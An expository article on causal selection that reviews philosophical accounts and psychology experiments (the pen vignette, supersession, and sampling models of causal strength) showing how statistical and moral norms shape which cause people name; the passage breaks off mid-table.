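# How norms shape which cause of a harm people single out, and whether an AI would keep that selection

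## What does it mean to call one event the cause of a harm?

An outcome can depend on many factors. Causal selection is the practice of calling one or a few of them the cause and treating the rest as background. The usual example is a forest fire that starts when someone drops a lit match on dry leaves. There would have been no fire if the match, the dry leaves or the oxygen in the air had been missing, yet people who hear the story say that the match caused it.

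Criminal guilt and insurance payouts can depend on which event is called the cause of a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that all legal systems hold that a person can be guilty of homicide only if he or she caused a death, and that an insurer who covers fire need not pay if something else caused the loss. People also make harm attributions all the time outside the courts, judging that a particular agent or event harmed a particular person. To do so, they have to pick something out of the many things the injury depended on.

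Oxygen is philosophers' usual example of a background condition, though perhaps not the best one. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, the philosopher of science Woodward cites a 1991 experiment by the psychologists Cheng and Novick, in which people did not count a factor that is always present as a cause at all. He therefore prefers the example of the dry leaves, which are common but not always present. He expects that people would agree that the leaves mattered to the fire and still pick the match as the cause, although he knows of no published experiment that tested this.

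### What depends on what

Causal selection is different from causal structure and actual causation. Causal structure is the set of facts about which events depend on which others and what would happen if someone changed any of them. Actual causation is the relation between two particular events when one caused the other, as when lighting a particular match caused a particular fire.

Philosophers and computer scientists write causal structure down in structural equations. Each variable stands for something that may happen, has the value 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and gets an equation showing what it depends on. Let M stand for the dropping of the match, L for the dryness of the leaves and F for the fire, and take the oxygen for granted:

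M = 1
L = 1
F = M ∧ L

The sign ∧ means "and", so there is a fire only if there is both a match and dry leaves. A structure like this, in which the outcome requires both factors, is called conjunctive. If a match and a lightning bolt both struck the same dry leaves and either was enough to start the fire, the last equation would need the sign ∨, which means "or", and the structure would be disjunctive.

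To find out what would have happened without the match, we replace M = 1 with M = 0, keep the other equations the same and solve again. The result is F = 0, which means no fire. This is an intervention, which sets one factor to a chosen value from outside and leaves the rest of the causal structure unchanged. Intervening on the leaves by setting L = 0 also gives F = 0. M and L have the same position in the equations, so the equations give no basis for calling one the cause and the other background.

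*Three Concepts of Causation* (Hitchcock, 2007) uses a field of oats to show why the words "from outside" matter. Eelworms threaten the crop. The number of eelworms affects both how much fumigant the farmers spread and how many worm-eating birds there are, so fumigant and birds vary together. Someone who only watches the field could use this correlation to predict the number of birds from the amount of fumigant. But if a farmer decides to change the amount of fumigant, the number of birds will not change, because the decision breaks the usual link between fumigant and eelworms. To predict the effect of that decision, the farmer needs to know the causal structure. Hitchcock regards that structure as an objective feature of the field. People may study it because they care about oats, but their interest has no effect on what depends on what.

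### Assassin and Backup

With the whole causal structure in hand, one might expect to be able to read off what caused what. The standard trouble is preemption, where one event brings about an outcome that a waiting second event would otherwise have brought about. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, use a small murder story. Assassin and Backup set off to poison Victim. Assassin puts poison in Victim's drink. Backup stands ready and would have poisoned the drink if Assassin had not. Victim drinks and dies. Their equations are these, with ¬ for "not":

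| Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AS = 1 | Assassin sets off |
| BS = 1 | Backup sets off |
| AP = AS | Assassin poisons the drink if he has set off |
| BP = BS ∧ ¬AP | Backup poisons the drink if he has set off and Assassin has not poisoned it |
| PD = AP ∨ BP | The drink contains poison if either man put it there |
| VD = PD | Victim dies if the drink contains poison |

If we intervene and set AP to 0, Backup steps in, so BP becomes 1, the drink still contains poison and Victim still dies. The death does not depend on what Assassin did, so the test that worked for the match fails here. Yet people judge that Assassin caused the death and that Backup did not.

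Lewis (1973) offers one repair in *Causation*, the paper that began a long line of theories built on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Lewis counts an event as a cause if a chain of dependence connects it to the effect. Once Backup has stood down, the death depends on Assassin's dose being in the glass, and the dose depends on Assassin's act. Lewis's account therefore makes Assassin's act a cause, even though the death would have happened without it.

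Hitchcock and Knobe sketch another repair, which compares what happened with a "normalized" version of the situation, where something more normal replaces whatever was abnormal. A man standing by with poison is abnormal, so the normalized version removes him by setting BS to 0. In that version, Victim dies if Assassin acts and lives if Assassin does not.

The word "normal" has now appeared in a case that seemed to be about plain fact, and it is open to dispute how much the verdict there depends on it. If people's verdict on Assassin depended on Backup's presence being unusual, they should be less sure of it in a country where every assassin travels with a backup, and it is hard to believe that they would be. Woodward makes a similar point about two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it first, but Billy's would have done so otherwise. Suzy's throw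 is the cause however often she throws rocks, and whether or not she had permission. He adds that experiments with simulated collisions, unpublished when he wrote, found ratings at the top of the scale for the preempting cause and at zero for the preempted one, however often each occurred. In the fire, by contrast, both factors mattered, and in such cases people typically rate the favoured factor higher without putting either at an extreme.

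Woodward concludes that some judgments of actual causation involve no causal selection. Hitchcock and Knobe see selection as part of the point of the concept. They argue that if "cause" applied equally to everything the outcome depended on, people could drop the word and talk only about dependence. In their view, the word is useful because it directs attention to the factor worth changing. Both positions are consistent with the match example. Cases of preemption support Woodward's, at least to the extent that they show people can judge from causal structure that one event caused another, without consulting anyone's rules.

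### Is the choice arbitrary?

For a long time, most philosophers who noticed causal selection thought it wasn't worth studying. John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic*, held that the real cause is the whole collection of conditions, and that we have, "philosophically speaking, no right" to give the name to one of them alone. Lewis listed some of the ways in which people choose: they may pick the abnormal causes, those under human control, those they think good or bad, or just the ones they want to talk about. He wrote that he had nothing to say about "these principles of invidious discrimination". He wanted to know what it is to be one of the causes at all, which he considered the prior question. His dismissal was milder than its reputation, since a footnote recommends another philosopher's account of selection as good enough for his purposes. But many who came after him concluded that selection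 reflects the speaker's concerns and has no system worth studying.

In *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, Bebb and Beebee call a concept of causation "egalitarian" if it ranks no cause above another, and they describe its uses. Anyone who judges actions by their consequences must first establish what those consequences were. A court may want to know what harms a defendant's negligence led to before it decides whether the defendant is culpable.

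A drawback of the egalitarian view is that it makes the list of causes very long. It counts the Big Bang and the absence of a hungry lion among the causes of an email. Bebb and Beebee also discuss a houseplant that dies because Jack, who promised his neighbour to water it, forgets and watches television. The Queen, who has never heard of the plant, also spends the day watching television. The plant would have lived if she had watered it. If both omissions count as events on which the death depended, the egalitarian has to say that the Queen caused the death just as much as Jack did.

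The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* that ordinary speakers follow principles when they separate causes from mere conditions, that courts rely on the same principles, and that the hard part is to state them. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992) reconstructs their account as starting from the factors without which the outcome would not have happened, apart from cases with several sufficient causes. To be a cause, such a factor must be either a voluntary human act or an abnormal condition, meaning one that is not part of the usual state or working of the thing in question. An arsonist's act is therefore a cause of a house fire, and failed brakes are a cause of a car crash. The oxygen in the house and the car's running engine are mere conditions, even though the fire and the crash would not have happened without them.

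What counts as abnormal depends on the place and on who is asking. Oxygen can be the cause of a fire in a laboratory meant to be free of oxygen. In Hart and Honoré's best-known example, an Indian peasant names the drought as the cause of a famine, while the World Food authority, which compares India with other countries, names the government's failure to build up reserves. A later event can also stop an earlier one from counting as the cause. A throws a lit cigarette into bracken, and just as the flames are dying, B, acting on his own, pours petrol on them and the forest burns down. B, not A, caused the forest fire, even though it would not have happened without A.

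Lipton accepts much of this but thinks that abnormality does not determine which factors are causes. The sun can warm a rock, and pneumonia can kill an old man, without anything abnormal happening. The drought and the empty stores would each help to explain the famine even if both were normal. Some abnormal factors are also not causes. Smith speeds for a while, slows to a normal speed and then collides with a lorry at a junction. If he had not been speeding earlier, he would have reached the junction at a different time and missed the lorry, but nobody would call the earlier speeding a cause of the accident. Lipton suggests that what matters is whether a factor made the outcome more likely, and the earlier speeding did not.

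These are good objections to the view that every cause must be abnormal. They are less effective against the weaker claim that when two factors both clearly mattered, people tend to pick the abnormal one as the cause. Psychologists have since tested that claim, most famously with a story about a professor and an assistant who both take pens from a receptionist's desk.

### Two kinds of norm

"Abnormal" can mean that something is rare or that it is wrong. A statistical norm is what usually happens, and a cold day in June departs from it. A prescriptive norm is what ought to happen. The rule against interrupting a speaker during a talk is a prescriptive norm, and it remains one even in a department where everyone interrupts. Some prescriptive norms are moral, while others come from the law, an institution's policies, or the proper function of a thing, such as the norm that brakes should stop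 a car.

Hitchcock and Knobe propose that people judge events on a single scale of normality, the degree to which an event fits statistical and prescriptive norms taken together. On their account, people combine the two kinds of norm because each is a rough guide to the other. People often expect others to do what is best, and they assume that a common choice can't be very bad. The forest fire example can't test this proposal because both kinds of norm lead to the same answer. Dropped matches are rarer than dry leaves, and people ought not to drop them.

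Neither prescriptive nor statistical norms appear in the equations. F = M ∧ L holds whether or not the forest has a fire ban. Statistical norms rest on frequencies, which are facts, but a frequency has to be counted over some class of cases. Bebb and Beebee retell an old philosophical story about Venusian scientists who watch a forest fire on Earth through a telescope. Suppose that lightning is common on Venus and oxygen is not. The forest rangers attribute the fire to the lightning, and the Venusians, so the story goes, would attribute it to the oxygen. The two groups can agree about what the fire depended on. They compare the forest with different places, and nothing about the fire itself makes one comparison the right one.

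Hitchcock concludes from such considerations that the objective core of causation is only causal structure, and that whatever people add when they say who was causally responsible depends on their values. Suppose he is right, and imagine a reasoner, human or artificial, with a mechanistic world model, one that represents causal structure and does not use norms to rank causes. This reasoner can work out what would have happened if the match had stayed in its box, or if either Jack or the Queen had watered the plant. It can also trace a murder back to a doctor whose failure to prescribe an effective contraceptive led to the murderer's birth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this death as an example of a consequence plainly too remote for the doctor to be responsible for. If norms are what lead everyone else to stop at the murderer, does "who harmed whom" still have a definite answer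 for a reasoner that does not use them?

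## How do statistical and moral norms change which cause people pick?

To test whether norms guide causal selection, an experimenter needs a story in which two acts have the same position in the causal structure but only one breaks a norm. *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (Knobe and Fraser, 2008) uses such a story. In a philosophy department, the receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take the pens, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them, although the receptionist keeps emailing reminders of the rule. One Monday, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message, and there are no pens left.

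Each participant rated either "Professor Smith caused the problem" or the same sentence about the assistant, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so nobody had to choose between the two. A footnote in *Cause and Norm* gives the average ratings, but not the number of participants. The sentence about the professor averaged 5.2 and the one about the assistant averaged 2.8, a difference too large to put down to chance. Since the midpoint of the scale is 4, people on the whole agreed that the professor caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant did, even though the problem would not have arisen if she had left her pen on the desk.

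Frequency can't easily explain this result, because the story says that both groups usually take pens. But the professor and the assistant also differ in seniority, and only one of them has a name. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe (2015) dealt with this by keeping the professor and changing the rule. In their second version, both groups are allowed to take pens and usually do, and the receptionist's emails remind everyone that they may. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, report that people who read this version were significantly less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. This is the better test because it compares the same act by the same person when it is forbidden and when it is allowed. The result is an example of abnormal inflation, the tendency to rate a factor in a conjunctive structure as more of a cause when it is abnormal.

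The rule can also be one that requires people to act. In a factory story that *Cause and Norm* takes from Knobe's earlier work, Lauren's job is to oil the machines and Jane's is not. Lauren forgets, and a machine breaks down. It would have kept running if either of them had oiled it. Knobe gave each version of the question to 35 people, who rated the claim that Lauren or Jane caused the breakdown on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 3.34 for Lauren and 0.37 for Jane. Jane, like the Queen in the houseplant example, had no duty to act, and her low score supports the expectation that ordinary speakers would not count such a person as a cause. People agreed only slightly on average that Lauren caused the breakdown, so the large gap between the scores comes from how firmly they rejected the claim about Jane.

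Most of these experiments use a single written story, so an odd feature of the story could explain the result. Henne, O'Neill and colleagues, in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, used videos of moving objects instead. Two balls collide, which sends one of them towards a goal, and a paddle may block the tube in the ball's path. Before each video, the experimenters said either that the balls were not supposed to collide or that the paddle was not supposed to do what it was about to do. They stopped the video before the ball reached the goal and asked what *would* cause it to get there. The 275 people whose answers they analysed chose an event more often when it broke the stated rule. This happened with all three arrangements of the objects, though the effect was much weaker in one. So abnormal inflation also occurs outside written stories, and people can select a cause before they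 know the outcome.

### When people disagree about the norm

In the pen story the experimenters stipulate the rule, but Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) relied on participants' own moral views of abortion and euthanasia. According to Icard and colleagues, people with opposing moral views of these acts made correspondingly opposing causal judgments about the people who performed them. If so, two people can agree about everything that happened and what depended on what, and still disagree about who caused a death.

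Experimenters can't randomly assign people to oppose abortion, so people on the two sides may differ in other beliefs that affect their answers. *Moral Appraisals Affect Doing/Allowing Judgments* is also about the line between doing something and allowing it, which is not quite the same as the choice between two causes that both mattered. The study is good evidence that moral views affect how people describe someone's part in a death, but less direct evidence about causal selection of the kind in the pen story.

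### How one person's act changes another's rating

In *Carter v. Towne* (1870), the defendant had sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could reach it, and the child found it and was injured. The court held that the sale was not the cause of the injury, because the mother and aunt had been negligent. The court's view of whether the seller had caused the harm therefore depended on what other people did after the sale was complete.

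*Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) introduced supersession, an effect in which people rate one factor in a conjunctive structure as less of a cause when the other factor is abnormal. In the first experiment, 60 people read about a couple, Sue and Bill, who each get one of a pair of bookends. Sue buys the left one from an antique shop, and Bill either buys or steals the right one from a friend. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each person caused the couple to possess the set. Bill's rating was 4.80 when he bought the bookend and 5.97 when he stole it, an increase called abnormal inflation. Sue's rating fell from 4.40 to 3.37, even though she did the same thing in both versions.

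The researchers had meant the outcome to be neutral, but when Bill had stolen his half, participants thought it was bad for the couple to own the pair. That may be why they saw Sue as less of a cause. A second experiment, with 120 people, therefore varied whether the outcome was good or bad separately from whether anyone broke a rule. Billy and Suzy log on to their company's central computer at the same moment, which unexpectedly deletes some emails containing either dangerous viruses or important customer information. Billy either has permission to log on at that time or does not. Suzy's causal rating fell from 4.12 to 2.13 when Billy broke the rule. It also fell, from 4.27 to 2.90, among those who read that the computer had deleted the viruses, although one might expect the employee who kept to the rules to get more credit for a good outcome.

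Two further experiments varied whether an outcome required both of two factors (conjunctive) or only one (disjunctive). In one, Billy and Suzy arrive in a room at 9 am and a motion detector goes off. Depending on the version, the detector responds only to two people or to anyone at all. Suzy is supposed to be there at that time, and Billy either is too or has been told not to come. In the other, Alex plays a board game in which he flips a coin and rolls two dice. The dice roll succeeds if the total is above 2, which happens 35 times in 36, or, in another version, above 11, which happens once in 36. He gets heads and rolls a 12. In the conjunctive version he needs both the coin and the dice to win, and in the disjunctive version either is enough. The table gives the average ratings of the factor that stayed the same (Suzy or the coin flip), from 234 people for the detector and 107 for the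 game.

| Story | Factor rated | Other factor normal | Other factor abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookends, both needed | Sue | 4.40 | 3.37 |
| Computer, both needed | Suzy | 4.12 | 2.13 |
| Detector, both needed | Suzy | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| Detector, either enough | Suzy | 4.62 | 4.53 |
| Game, both needed | Coin | 5.19 | 2.88 |
| Game, either enough | Coin | 4.27 | 4.46 |

Supersession appears in every row where both factors were needed and disappears where either was enough. The groups were too small to show that the effect in those latter rows is exactly zero, but the contrast between the two structures was statistically significant in both experiments. Kominsky and colleagues had predicted this contrast. When the detector needs two people, Suzy's arrival sets it off only because Billy is there too, and Billy should not be there. When one person is enough, she would have set it off whatever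 he did.

Kominsky and colleagues reject the idea that supersession happens because the total amount of causation is fixed, so that people can judge one person more of a cause only by judging another less of one. They point to earlier experiments in which participants held several people each fully responsible for an outcome that required all of their contributions. Their own detector experiment can't settle the point, because it asked only about Suzy. If Billy's rating had risen while hers stayed the same, that would have been direct evidence against a fixed total, but there is no reason to assume that it would have risen. When Icard and colleagues later studied how people rate the abnormal factor itself in disjunctive structures, they found that people rated it as less of a cause when it was abnormal, an effect called abnormal deflation.

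### A broken rule and the order of events

When two people act one after the other, timing can also affect which of them is seen as the cause. Earlier research had found that if successive events do not depend on one another, people tend to name the last one before the outcome as the cause. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014), in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, used an earlier version of the computer story to test what happens when this tendency conflicts with a norm. Alice and Zoe work for the same company, and nobody knows that if both are logged in at once, the central computer will send an empty email to an address that does not exist. In some versions, company policy allows only Alice to log in during the morning, so that someone is always free to answer the phone, but Zoe logs in that morning anyway.

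The researchers gave each of 2,022 people one of 18 versions of the story. Of these, 1,283 said whether Alice, Zoe, both or neither had caused the outcome, or that they were not sure. The others rated how much praise or blame each woman deserved. When there was no policy and the two logged in together, 81.5% said both had caused the email. When Zoe logged in first and Alice followed half an hour later, 36.4% said both and 47.7% named Alice alone. With the order reversed, 42.5% said both and 40.0% named Zoe alone. So people leaned towards the later person, but a large share still named both women.

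The policy had a much bigger effect. When the two women logged in together and Zoe was breaking the rule, 80.4% said that she alone had caused the email. When she also logged in first, which counted in her favour, that share fell to 62.7%, but only 14.7% named Alice alone, compared with nearly half when there was no rule. So the broken rule outweighed the preference for the later agent, even though the rule was about answering the phone and had nothing to do with the email.

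Participants may pick Zoe alone because the policy made her count for more or because it made Alice count for less, and these answers do not show which. The ratings Kominsky and colleagues collected with their version of the story suggest that both happen. When Billy broke the rule, his rating rose from 3.97 to 5.98 and Suzy's fell by about as much.

Reuter and colleagues also found that when neither woman had broken a rule, a bad outcome made people reluctant to name either as a cause. In one version there is no policy, both women log in together, and the computer deletes important customer information. Only 48.6% said that both had caused the outcome, and 43.2% said that neither had, compared with 11.1% who said neither when the outcome was a harmless empty email. The acts were equally normal in both versions, and neither woman could have known what would happen, so something other than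 normality affected the answers. People may have been partly answering a question about blame. When Zoe had broken the rule, most people named her whether the outcome was good, bad or neutral.

### Do the two kinds of norm work in the same way?

The detector and the dice game produced the same pattern, even though one involved a prohibition and the other only a probability. Kominsky and colleagues treat this as evidence that people use a single notion of normality. Separate explanations would both have to account for why supersession occurs in conjunctive structures but not in disjunctive ones. This argument from simplicity is reasonable but limited, because participants in the dice game rated only the claim that Alex won because of the coin flip, not the role of the dice. The experiment therefore shows that an unlikely event lowers the rating of another factor, but not whether the unlikely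 event's own rating goes up.

The evidence about frequency is less consistent for human conduct. The review *Causation: Empirical Trends and Future Directions* (Rose and Danks, 2012) describes an experiment by Sytsma, Livengood and Rose that removed the rules from the pen story and varied how often people took pens. What was usual in the group had no effect on the ratings, but people rated someone acting in his usual way as much more of a cause than someone acting out of character, which is the opposite of abnormal inflation. Sytsma and his colleagues had expected this because they think such judgments are about responsibility, and people tend to excuse a lapse that is out of character. Even if that explanation is wrong, the result is a problem for the claim that anything statistically unusual gains in causal rating. Unusual human acts may be abnormal in a different way from unlikely chance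 events, such as a roll of the dice.

Research that does not ask about causes also supports the idea of a single scale. *Normality* (Bear and Knobe, 2017) reports four studies in which people's judgments of what is normal were influenced both by how they thought things are and by how they thought things should be. For example, suppose people think that adults watch four hours of television a day on average and that two hours would be ideal. If their idea of the normal mixes the average and the ideal, they should give a figure below four hours. An earlier conference paper, *Folk Judgments of Normality*, reached the same general conclusion in three experiments. In two of them, the mixture also helped to explain how people use gradable adjectives, words such as "large" that can apply to a greater or lesser degree. *The Average Isn't Normal* (Knobe, 2022) goes further, arguing that this value-laden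 notion is the ordinary one and that what needs explaining is why scientists so often use the pure average.

These studies make it plausible that people have a mixed notion of normality available when they think about causes, but they do not show that people use it for that purpose or that the mixture is always the same. Icard and colleagues assume that an event is abnormal to the extent that it violates either kind of norm, and they acknowledge that they have not worked out how people combine the two.

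The closest to a direct comparison is an experiment by Roxborough and Cumby (2009), which Icard and colleagues summarise. It changes the receptionist case so that assistants may take pens but never do, while professors may not but always do. Participants still tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not. The prescriptive norm seems to have outweighed the statistical one, even though the difference in frequency was as large as it could be.

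It is hard to derive a general weight for each kind of norm from this result. If Sytsma and his co-authors are right that people rate someone more highly as a cause for doing what he usually does, then the professors' habit counted against them just as the rule did, and the story did not set the two norms against each other. The rule also concerned only office pens, and a more serious prohibition might count for more. To measure the weights, an experimenter would need to gradually vary both the seriousness of the rule and the frequency of the act until people rate the two candidates equally. The experiments on causes described here compared only a few fixed cases. They let us predict which of two people most participants will name when only one has broken a rule. The prediction is much less certain when one person has done something forbidden but common and the other something permitted but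 very rare.

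## What kind of reasoning would produce this pattern?

In the pen story, the shortage depended on the professor's act and the assistant's act in exactly the same way, so an explanation has to show how a rule about pens affects a judgment about what caused the shortage. Hitchcock and Knobe propose that people look for causes by imagining how things could have gone differently, and that norms affect which possibilities they imagine. People can easily imagine the professor buying his own pen, which would have left one on the desk. The assistant leaving hers would have had the same result, but few people would think of that, because she was entitled to take it.

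Research on imagination gives this idea some support. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2018) cites Kahneman and Miller's 1986 observation that when people imagine an event had not happened, they tend to undo something exceptional in what led up to it, not something routine. *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity* (Icard and Knobe, 2016) summarises related findings. When asked how a story could have gone differently, people tend to mention things that happen often and things they consider good. When experimenters suggest a possibility, people rate it as more relevant if it fits the rules. These studies make it plausible that norms affect causal judgments through the imagination, but they did not ask about causes, so a theory still has to connect the possibilities people imagine to the causal ratings they give.

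### Ranking possible worlds by normality

Halpern and Hitchcock's theory starts with the structural equations and ranks possible worlds from more to less normal, though it may leave some pairs unranked. A world is one complete setting of the variables, such as "the professor takes a pen, the assistant does not, and there is no shortage". The equations determine what would have happened if someone had acted differently, and the ranking affects only which of those possibilities count when people look for a cause.

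To show that a factor was a cause, we need a possible world in which changing that factor prevents the outcome. Halpern and Hitchcock call such a world a witness. In the professor's witness, he leaves the pen and the assistant takes hers. In the assistant's witness, she leaves the pen and he takes his. Neither world has a shortage, but the professor's witness is more normal because everyone follows the rule, whereas he still breaks it in the assistant's. Halpern and Hitchcock grade each candidate cause by its most normal witness, so the professor comes out as more of a cause.

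Halpern and Hitchcock also propose a stricter condition, under which a witness counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. This deals with a problem for any theory that relies on equations alone. Suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee. A bodyguard, who doesn't know this, adds an antidote, and the man drinks the coffee and survives. Either the assassin's restraint or the antidote would have been enough for him to survive, so the equation has the same form as the one for a fire that either a match or a lightning bolt could have started. Yet we would call both the match and the lightning causes of the fire, while they expect most people to deny that the antidote caused the man to survive. To show that the antidote made a difference, we have to imagine poison in the coffee, which is less normal than what happened, but for the match we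 only have to imagine a day with no match and no lightning.

Halpern and Hitchcock describe four positions that philosophers have taken on whether a neighbour who fails to water some flowers causes their death, and show that the theory can represent each one with a suitable ranking of worlds by normality. This helps to state exactly what the philosophers disagree about. But because the theory is so flexible, it makes no prediction about ordinary people until someone has established, independently of their causal judgments, which worlds they consider more normal.

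Even with the ranking settled, the theory can't explain abnormal deflation in disjunctive structures. Suppose that Billy and Suzy are both in the room and the motion detector responds to anyone at all. Either of them would have set it off alone, so each makes a difference only if we imagine the other absent too. The witness for each is therefore an empty room, and the two must get the same grade, however many rules Billy has broken.

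### From imagined possibilities to a number

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe's model replaces the ranking with probabilities. There are usually too many alternatives to consider them all, so the model assumes that people imagine a few at random and that normal possibilities come to mind more often. Suppose that a factor C, another factor A and an outcome E all occurred. Icard and Knobe describe how someone could judge how strongly C caused E by repeating these steps:

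1. Imagine a possibility in which C either occurs or does not. The more normal C is, the more often it occurs in what the person imagines. Call this probability P(C).
2. If C does not occur, test whether it was necessary. Keep A as it actually was and work out whether E would still have happened. Count a success if it would not.
3. If C does occur, test whether it was sufficient. Forget what A actually was, imagine it afresh with probability P(A), and work out whether E happens. Count a success if it does.
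4. The strength of C as a cause is the share of successes over all the rounds.

With enough rounds, this share settles at a fixed value:

strength of C = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

Here "necessity" and "sufficiency" stand for the probability that each test succeeds. In a conjunctive structure, E never happens without C, so the necessity test always succeeds and necessity is 1. The sufficiency test succeeds only when the person also imagines A, so sufficiency is P(A). The formula then becomes:

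strength of C = 1 − P(C) + P(C)P(A)

This equals 1 − P(C)(1 − P(A)), so as long as A is not certain, strength falls as C becomes more normal, which is called abnormal inflation. Strength also falls as A becomes less normal, which is called supersession.

In a disjunctive structure the necessity test always fails, because A actually occurred and would have produced E without C. The sufficiency test always succeeds. That leaves:

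strength of C = P(C)

Now an abnormal factor gets a low score. The formula also no longer contains A, which is why, on this model, supersession disappears when either factor is enough.

In an invented medical case, a doctor writes a prescription that hospital rules forbid, a nurse gives the patient a routine dose of another drug, and the patient is injured. Suppose that, out of every ten ways people imagine events could go, the doctor writes the prescription in one and the nurse gives the dose in nine.

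| Factor | Probability of imagining it | Strength if the injury required both | Strength if either was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden prescription | 0.1 | 1 − 0.1 + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Routine dose | 0.9 | 1 − 0.9 + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.19 | 0.9 |

If the injury required both drugs, the model predicts that people will say the prescription caused it. In nine rounds out of ten, they imagine the doctor not prescribing the drug, and each time the patient is fine. When they judge the dose, they usually imagine the nurse giving it and ask whether it would have been enough to injure the patient. It usually wouldn't have been, because they rarely imagine the prescription alongside it. But if either drug alone would have injured the patient, the model predicts that people will tend to name the routine dose rather than the forbidden prescription, which will surprise anyone who thinks the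 wrongdoer should always be the main cause.

The probabilities in the table represent how much people tend to imagine an event, not how likely they think it is. The value 0.1 means that people tend to imagine the doctor following the rule, even if they know that doctors at this hospital write the forbidden prescription every day. Icard and Knobe compare this to watching someone work on a hard puzzle, where we think of the good moves she could make even if we doubt that she will find them. Similarly, someone who believes that the police almost never respect a certain right may still think first of what would have happened if they had respected it.

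Norms enter the model only through these probabilities, and the two tests depend only on causal structure. Someone could follow the same four steps using plain frequencies instead. At a hospital where doctors write the forbidden prescription as often as nurses give the routine dose, that person would assign both a probability of 0.9. If the injury required both drugs, each would have a strength of 0.91, leaving no reason to single out the doctor.

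Icard and colleagues give the necessity test more weight when the cause is abnormal. This follows from a simple assumption, that the possibility a person happens to imagine determines which test he or she carries out. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had already proposed a measure that combines necessity and sufficiency, but, as Woodward points out, its weights are the reverse of theirs. Pearl's measure is P(A) in a conjunctive structure and 1 − P(A) in a disjunctive one. Neither contains P(C), so Pearl's measure can't explain why people change their rating of an event when that event itself becomes abnormal, whereas the model from Icard and colleagues can. Still, they already knew about abnormal inflation and supersession when they designed it, so results that nobody had yet looked for are a better test.

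### Two predictions that went further

One of these was abnormal deflation. If the motion detector responds to anyone, the model predicts that Billy will seem less of a cause when he isn't supposed to be in the room. Icard and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in two experiments, asking people to rate on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that someone had caused the outcome. Their stories included versions of the motion detector and the shared computer. Icard and Knobe report that the prediction held for both prescriptive and statistical norms. In the conjunctive stories, though, being unusual raised an event's causal rating less than half as much as being morally wrong did.

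Gerstenberg and Icard (2020) found similar results for the movements of physical objects. According to Woodward, they asked people which of two sentences with "because" better described what happened. Since people had to choose between the two causes, the pattern does not depend on having people rate one cause at a time.

The other prediction is that supersession should be weaker when the person being judged has also broken a rule. According to the model, the other person's conduct matters only in the sufficiency test. If Sam is being judged and has broken a rule, people mostly imagine him not doing so and test for necessity, where Brook's conduct makes no difference. If Sam has kept to the rules, people mostly test for sufficiency, and Brook's conduct matters a good deal. It also follows that breaking a rule should raise a person's rating more when the other person has broken one too.

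In *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) tested this with 1,000 people and five stories about Sam and Brook. In one story, a library has two copies of a new book. Each man either borrows a copy properly or, if he owes too much in late fees to borrow, slips one into his bag. A third reader then finds no copies left. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Sam caused the library to have no copies left.

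Across the five stories, breaking a rule raised Sam's rating by 2.30 points when Brook had followed the rules and by 2.75 when Brook had also broken one. Brook's rule-breaking lowered Sam's rating by 0.88 points when Sam had followed the rules and by 0.43 when he had broken one. Both comparisons describe the same 0.45-point difference, which was in the predicted direction and statistically significant, though not by a wide margin.

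The second experiment was larger and used objects with a proper function. In one story, a machine buzzes only if a red wire and a black wire both touch the battery, and each wire is either supposed to touch it or supposed to be somewhere else. Another story was about an alien's organs. Among 3,000 people, a malfunction in one part raised that part's rating by 0.98 when the other part was working properly and by 1.55 when it was not. This result is clearer, although the researchers excluded 2,060 people who had failed a comprehension question or shared an internet address with another participant. A 2019 abstract, *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, had already reported the same pattern among 1,008 people.

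The finding suggests that people do not divide up a fixed amount of causation, a question that Kominsky and colleagues' detector experiment could not settle. If the total were fixed, Brook's causal rating would have to fall by as much as Sam's rose when Sam broke a rule. Sam's rating rises more when Brook has also broken a rule, so Brook's should fall more in that case. But when someone else breaks a rule, ratings fall less for people who have broken one themselves than for people who haven't. Participants rated only Sam, so this argument treats Sam and Brook as interchangeable, but their roles in the library story are the same.

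The model predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. If people imagine permitted acts nine times in ten and forbidden ones once in ten, breaking a rule should raise Sam's strength by 0.08 when Brook behaves well and by 0.72 when Brook does not, a ninefold difference. In the first experiment, the larger rise was only about a fifth bigger than the smaller one. The probabilities may be closer together than 0.1 and 0.9, and ratings on a seven-point scale may not scale linearly with strength. Until someone measures the probabilities separately, the experiments support the model's general shape but not its exact numbers.

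### A rival measure

In 2020, the psychologist Tadeg Quillien proposed the counterfactual effect size model. In the simple version that Gill and colleagues describe, people again imagine possibilities in proportion to how normal they are. But instead of switching between two tests, they judge the strength of a cause by how strongly it correlates with the outcome across all the possibilities they have imagined. *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) develops this approach further.

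For the medical case, this gives much the same answers. If the injury required both drugs, its correlation is 0.94 with the forbidden prescription and 0.10 with the routine dose. If either drug was enough, the figures swap. We can tell the models apart only in cases where their predictions differ, such as the one in which both people break a rule. The table shows each model's predictions when a permitted act has a probability of 0.9 and a forbidden one 0.1.

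| Sam | Brook | Strength of Sam's act by the two tests | Strength of Sam's act by correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the rule | Keeps the rule | 0.91 | 0.69 |
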